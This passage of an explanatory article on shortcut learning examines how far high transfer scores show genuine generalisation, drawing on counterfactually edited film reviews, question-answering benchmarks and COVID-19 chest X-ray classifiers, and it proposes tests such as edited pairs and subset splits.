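The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives more weight to examples from small groups, which discourages the use of the shortcut. They then compare how probable each model makes the correct labels in the worst group:

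*K* = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

A high *K* means that the shortcut is a major source of difficulty. *K* is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which partly explains why discouraging the shortcut helps on Waterbirds but not on NICO++.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects on different backgrounds, failed all three criteria. The standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, met the first two criteria but not the third. Bell and colleagues note that its creators never intended it as a test of shortcuts. The result is also uncertain because *K* depends on the type of model. Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and another network for images, and warn against comparing the two, but nearly all the other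 benchmarks consist of images.

Their advice is to calculate *K* for one's own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. They tested this on eight datasets and report that it gave the best result on five, but one of the five was a tie, and the largest gain over the next best strategy was 1.1 points. On a sixth dataset, following the advice lost 7.7 points. Averaged over all eight datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with this strategy, 72.3% when choosing the method with the best average over valid benchmarks, and 71.5% when averaging over all benchmarks. Leaving out invalid benchmarks therefore has somewhat better support than choosing the benchmark with the closest *K*.

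Calculating *K* also requires knowing which examples contain the shortcut, and a developer who is still searching for one does not know this. In that case, it helps to compare the classifiers on at least two related domains that are likely to break different shortcuts. If the ranking differs between domains, the developer should check the artefacts in both, then give more weight to the domain closer to the intended use. Some test sets should get no weight. In question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* found some that were worse guides to shortcut reliance than a simple in-domain test.

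## What a high transfer score shows about semantic generalisation

If a classifier does well on documents from a new source, it must have learned something that predicts the label in both sources. Ribeiro and colleagues would take high accuracy on the religion web pages as a sign that what carries over is "semantic content" rather than headers or the names of prolific posters. "Semantic content" could mean several things, and a high score supports some of these readings much better than others.

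| Claim | Support from a high transfer score |
|---|---|
| The score does not depend on artefacts found only in the training source | Strong |
| The score does not depend on any artefact | Weak, unless the developer has checked that the two sources share none |
| The classifier uses words related to the topic | Fairly good, once shared artefacts are unlikely |
| The classifier grasps what the text says | Very little |

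A high transfer score shows that a classifier can label documents correctly without the artefacts missing from the new test set, including any that nobody has noticed. The classifier may still rely on those artefacts wherever they occur. For example, it might follow the header when there is one and use the vocabulary otherwise. It could then label 90% of the web pages correctly, since they have no headers, and still put a Christian's newsgroup message in the atheism class because of a "Posting" line.

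Ruling out all artefacts is harder because both sources may contain the same one, and a model's pretraining data may include the test pages. If no artefact explains the score, topic words such as "church" and "atheist" are the most likely remaining explanation, although a difference in writing style that exists in both sources could also produce a good score.

### Topic words without understanding

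A classifier can use relevant words without capturing what a page means. For example, suppose a classifier adds up word weights and predicts Christianity if the total is positive and atheism if it is negative. It gives "God" and "church" a weight of +1 each, "atheist" −2, and every other word zero.

| Text | Total | Prediction | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our church thanks God for a good harvest. | +2 | Christianity | Christian |
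| The atheist society meets on Tuesday. | −2 | Atheism | Atheist |
| I was an atheist until I found God. | −1 | Atheism | Christian |
| Why I left the church and gave up on God. | +2 | Christianity | Atheist |

Better weights might fix the last two rows, but no weights can fix the following pair:

- I was an atheist and became a Christian.
- I was a Christian and became an atheist.

Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so any classifier that ignores word order must give them the same label, including the support vector machine that Ribeiro and colleagues used, even though its boundary is curved. It could not have understood sentences like these even if it had labelled every web page correctly, so a perfect score would have meant that the pages could be sorted without understanding them.

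Pages on one side that are mainly about the other may be too rare to affect the score much. If they make up 5% of the pages on each side, a classifier that always recognises the topic and nothing else gets them all wrong but still classifies 95% of all pages correctly.

Whether relying on topic is a fault depends on what the label means. A search engine that groups pages by subject needs a label for topic, so the classifier is right to use it. In a survey of what people believe, topic is a shortcut that works on almost any website.

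### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Film reviews provide a real example of good transfer without much understanding. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of a review while changing no more than necessary. In one review, the description of a fictional world changed from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". In another, one of the "worst" scenes in a sports film became one of the "wildest", and the rating rose from 3 to 8 out of 10.

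A linear classifier based on individual words, trained on 1,707 original reviews, labelled 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of their rewritten versions. With 488 test reviews, the margin of error on the 51% is about 4.4 points, so the classifier may have done no better than guessing.

The same type of classifier transfers quite well. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) trained one on the original film reviews and got 79.9% accuracy on Yelp reviews, which are mostly of restaurants and other businesses. Its in-domain accuracy was 87.8% rather than 80%, so the settings or test reviews must have differed between the two papers, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between 79.9% and 51%.

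In the later paper, the researchers also tested what the transfer score depended on. When they replaced the passages that bear on the verdict with random words and retrained the classifier, accuracy on Yelp fell by about 29 points, to roughly 51%. When they replaced the other passages instead, accuracy on Yelp rose by 1.5 points, although in-domain accuracy fell by about 10. The classifier therefore relied on relevant words to succeed on Yelp, which is good evidence for the claim about topic words (here, sentiment words), but it still could not reliably tell a review from its opposite.

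The 51% needs careful interpretation because the rewritten reviews test more than understanding. The words that workers left unchanged now accompany the opposite label. In the original reviews, "horror" was among the strongest signs of an unfavourable verdict, and "romance" of a favourable one. When an unfavourable review of a horror film is rewritten as favourable, it still contains "horror". In the two-feature model, this would be a shortcut whose correlation with the label has reversed, so a classifier that relies on genre will do badly even if it also recognises praise.

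Scoring the original and rewritten reviews together prevents the classifier from gaining accuracy from unchanged words, because each of those words then occurs equally often with both labels. On this combined set, the linear classifier's accuracy was about 65.5%, the average of 80% and 51%. That is better than chance but far below its in-domain score.

The two scores also limit how many pairs the classifier can have got completely right. If it labels both versions correctly in a share *b* of the pairs and both wrongly in a share *w*, then

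0.80 + 0.51 = 1 + *b* − *w*

so *b* is at least 31%. It can't be more than 51%, the accuracy on the rewritten reviews. Independent guesses would get both right in 25% of pairs. A developer who saves the predictions can report *b* directly, and it is a more demanding measure than accuracy, since a classifier that always gives the same answer scores zero.

Taking word order into account does not solve the problem by itself. The accuracy of a neural network that processes words in sequence fell from 79.3% to 55.7% on the rewritten reviews. BERT's accuracy fell less on reviews, but this resilience did not carry over to natural language inference, where it lost more than 30 points after workers had rewritten one sentence in each pair.

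### Shortcuts shared by question-answering datasets

In the film-review study, people controlled which words changed, but ordinary related-domain test sets lack this control. Question answering shows how much such test sets can differ as tests of shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues examined ten models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model must find the words in a passage that answer a question. Five of the models were among the most downloaded for this task, and the researchers trained the other five.

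They considered five known shortcuts. A model may prefer an answer that

- is close to words from the question
- is the first name, place or other item of the type the question asks for
- matches rare words in the question
- contains words from the question
- has a particular length.

Researchers measured reliance on a shortcut by dividing SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculating the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that gets 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second loses a tenth of its accuracy, so its reliance is 10%.

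They then ranked the ten models by average reliance and by their scores on SQuAD and five outside datasets. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

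| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Pairs in the same order | Reliance of a model trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% | 3.1% |
| SQuAD, held-out questions | 0.70 | 85% | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% | 3.2% |

A developer who chose a model by its score on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions would have learned less about its reliance on shortcuts than from the in-domain test. The ranking by NewsQA score agrees well overall with the ranking by shortcut reliance, but T5-Large scores highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions with an average reliance of 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

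The differences among the top four test sets are too small to mean much. With ten models there are only 45 pairs, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs. The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA elsewhere, and ranking the models by their published average reliance gives 0.78. The contrast between the top four and the bottom two is more reliable. Unrelated rankings of ten models would rarely give a τ above 0.5 but could easily give 0.25 or 0.09.

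A test set can also show high agreement without breaking any shortcut, because better models tend both to score higher on all tests and to rely less on shortcuts. This is presumably why the in-domain test does fairly well.

The results for answer length are more worrying than the averages. Every model lost between 10% and 17% of its accuracy on questions where this shortcut fails, a larger drop than for any other shortcut. Yet no test set consistently ranked models that relied less on answer length above those that relied more. The highest τ was 0.29, for TriviaQA. For NaturalQuestions, τ was −0.47, so models that did better there tended to rely more on answer length. With ten models and many comparisons, the negative figure could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the shortcut helped on both datasets.

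The last column is the main evidence that the datasets do share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. Those trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied less on average, but they still showed significant reliance on three and four of the seven shortcuts that Štefánik and colleagues inspected. (The rankings use only the five that mattered for most models.)

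This evidence is indirect because the questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons. A model trained on TriviaQA may be weaker on SQuAD in general and lose more accuracy on hard questions without having learned the shortcut. To separate these explanations, one could match the two groups of questions for difficulty, for example by how often people answer them correctly.

TriviaQA also shows why a test set shouldn't be judged by a single property. Scores on TriviaQA ranked the models best, but a model trained on it relied heavily on shortcuts. The researchers found no clear connection between how good a dataset is for training and how good it is for testing. They suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rank models badly because of their format. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so the scores may mostly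 measure how well a model handles these.

The study covers one task and only shortcuts that were already known. It also compares rankings, so it provides little evidence about a score that is high in absolute terms. The models' answers exactly matched the correct ones only 37–48% of the time on TriviaQA, compared with 81–89% on SQuAD.

### Shared shortcuts in chest X-rays

In a well-known case from medical imaging, some shortcuts still worked after a change of hospital and others failed. Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Their positive and negative images usually came from different places. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on such data and tested them on images from other hospitals.

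They built two datasets. In the mixed set, positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital. In the Spanish set, both classes came from the same region, though from partly different hospitals and periods. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the results for the main network:

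| Training data | In-domain ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish set | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Nine other network designs showed the same pattern. A change in the meaning of the label did not explain the gap. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs, but the gap remained when images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

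Some of the shortcuts failed in the new hospitals. One was the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front. In the mixed set, 26% of the images in the positive collection and 40% in the negative one were front-to-back. In the Spanish set, the figures were 58% and 5%. A classifier trained on the Spanish set that used only beam direction would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.77 on that set and 0.43 on the mixed set, which is worse than guessing.

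Other shortcuts still worked across datasets. In both datasets, a larger share of the COVID-19 patients were men, and patients' positions differed consistently between the classes. DeGrave retrained the networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and every ROC-AUC was about 0.95 or higher, even when the networks were tested on the other dataset. The networks could therefore recognise a patient's sex in images from a new hospital and use it to predict the disease there.

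Editing the images gave more direct evidence. Hospitals put small letters on X-rays to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letters differed between the classes. In one negative image, replacing the letter with one from a positive image raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive images, raised the probability from about one in 76,000 to 0.8%. Both changes had far more effect than moving random patches of the same size, and the pattern held in a larger random sample.

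DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on outside data may not be enough to detect a model that relies on shortcuts, because the same shortcuts can work there. They also estimate that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They reason that about half of that performance disappeared in the new hospitals, and that shared shortcuts account for some of the rest.

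There is stronger evidence that shared shortcuts exist than there is for how much they raise the score. If 60% of the positive patients and 50% of the negative ones were men, sex alone would give a ROC-AUC of only 0.55. Nobody measured how much all the shared shortcuts together contributed to the 0.76. The external test also revealed a serious problem, since the score fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The case shows that shortcuts can contribute to a transfer score, but it isn't an example of a model that passed an external test entirely because of them.

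Later work has found other shared shortcuts and ways to look for them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study that found the chest-drain shortcut for collapsed lungs in two of the most widely used X-ray collections, so the shortcut would still be available to a model trained on one and tested on the other. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate the positive and negative images in a dataset, its property is available as a shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

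Other shortcuts hold in many hospitals because they come from the disease itself. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports on a study of more than 8,000 patient samples, in which models predicted mutations from images of tumours. Mutations in a gene called BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a defect in how cells repair DNA. A model can learn to predict the mutation from signs of the defect, and it will be right about patients who have both. The religion classifier makes a similar mistake when it recognises the topic but misses the belief. Checking for scanner marks or hospital names would not help, because this shortcut does not involve an artefact. According to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable Shortcuts*, a model that relies on the defect could have a high overall ROC-AUC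 and still misguide treatment, because the two conditions require different drugs.

### Tests that add to the evidence

A high score on several related domains is stronger evidence than a high score on one, provided the domains were produced in different ways. Suppose a shortcut has a 30% chance of working in any one new domain. If three domains were independent, it would have a 2.7% chance of working in all three. But three collections of web pages are not independent, because they share the conventions of the web. For the religion classifier, a better choice would be web pages, printed books, and transcripts of sermons and of talks by atheists. The developer should report each score separately.

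More domains won't help with a shortcut that works everywhere, such as using the topic to predict belief. For that, the developer can divide the test set by whether the shortcut gives the right answer. Suppose a simple count of topic words is right about 900 of 1,000 web pages and wrong about 100, and the classifier does as follows:

| Pages | Classifier right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 900 where topic words indicate the right class | 882 | 98% |
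| 100 where they indicate the wrong class | 28 | 28% |
| All 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

The classifier scores 91% overall but does worse than guessing on the pages that require it to follow what the author says. Even with only 100 such pages, the 95% interval for its accuracy on them is about 20% to 37%. An accuracy of 70% would have been harder to interpret, because these pages may be difficult for everyone. Asking a few people to label them would show how difficult they are.

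A developer could also label the same web pages twice, once by topic and once by the author's belief, and see which labels the classifier's answers match more often. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* uses a similar method to test whether COVID-19 models are really detecting pneumonia. It changes which patients count as positive, and one version of the test includes every type of pneumonia.

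Another option is a subset in which an artefact appears equally often in both classes, but it needs a control. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports tests on images with artificial shortcuts spread evenly over the classes. A model trained without any shortcut also did much worse on images with added noise, because the noise made them harder to interpret. A drop in accuracy therefore did not prove that a model had used the noise as a shortcut.

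Minimally edited pairs test the strongest claim most directly, and they are affordable. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each rewritten review, which took about five minutes, so 488 rewritten reviews would cost about $317 in wages and take about 41 hours. They asked two workers to rewrite each review, checked every result and rejected about 2%.

The instructions must specify what the label means. Changing "I found God" to "I never found God" reverses the author's belief but keeps the topic, so it fairly tests only a classifier meant to detect belief. The edited text should also be plausible. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which applies the method to the same film reviews, requires each new version to be coherent and factually consistent. In one example, the edit changes a viewer from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused", and from feeling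 "quite sick" by the end to "quite happy".

Edited texts can contain artefacts of their own. When trained on rewritten reviews, the neural network that processes words in sequence scored 89.1% on other rewritten reviews but only 62.5% on the originals. This is partly because it learned to associate genre words with the opposite verdict, but workers may also have had favourite ways of reversing a verdict. When two workers edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so the instruction to change "no more than necessary" left them a lot of freedom. Using several editors and including some rewrites that keep the verdict would make it easier to notice if a classifier responds to the editing itself.

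Software can now make the edits for images. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that modifies real chest X-rays, and its results suggest that leading diagnostic models use shortcuts. Adding the modified images to the models' training data reduced their use of shortcuts and improved their scores both in-domain and on two outside collections.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

The transfer test needs no list of shortcuts, which is the best reply to these doubts about it. Someone must have thought of a shortcut before they can swap its marker or select pages on which it fails. A test set from another source can break shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and their failures all lower the same score. Edited pairs share part of this advantage because they neutralise whatever the editors leave unchanged, but the edited texts stay close to the source of the originals.

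The COVID-19 studies support this reply. Several groups had examined their networks by publishing saliency maps for one to three X-rays, and none noted a shortcut. Scores on X-rays from another hospital would have shown that something was wrong, even if nobody had thought of side markers or shoulders.

A list of shortcuts can be correct but incomplete. DeGrave and colleagues knew from their edits that the networks used the side markers, so they removed the markers by cropping every image to its central 75% and retrained the networks. Scores on the other dataset did not improve, probably because the networks switched to other shortcuts still in the images. A developer who checked only for markers would have thought the problem was solved.

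Collecting the two classes in the same way did help. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period. This dataset was only about a twentieth the size of the original Spanish set, but the ROC-AUC on the mixed set rose from 0.70 to 0.80, and the in-domain and transfer scores differed little. The network's saliency maps were also more concentrated on the lungs, although they still highlighted some of the regions associated with shortcuts.
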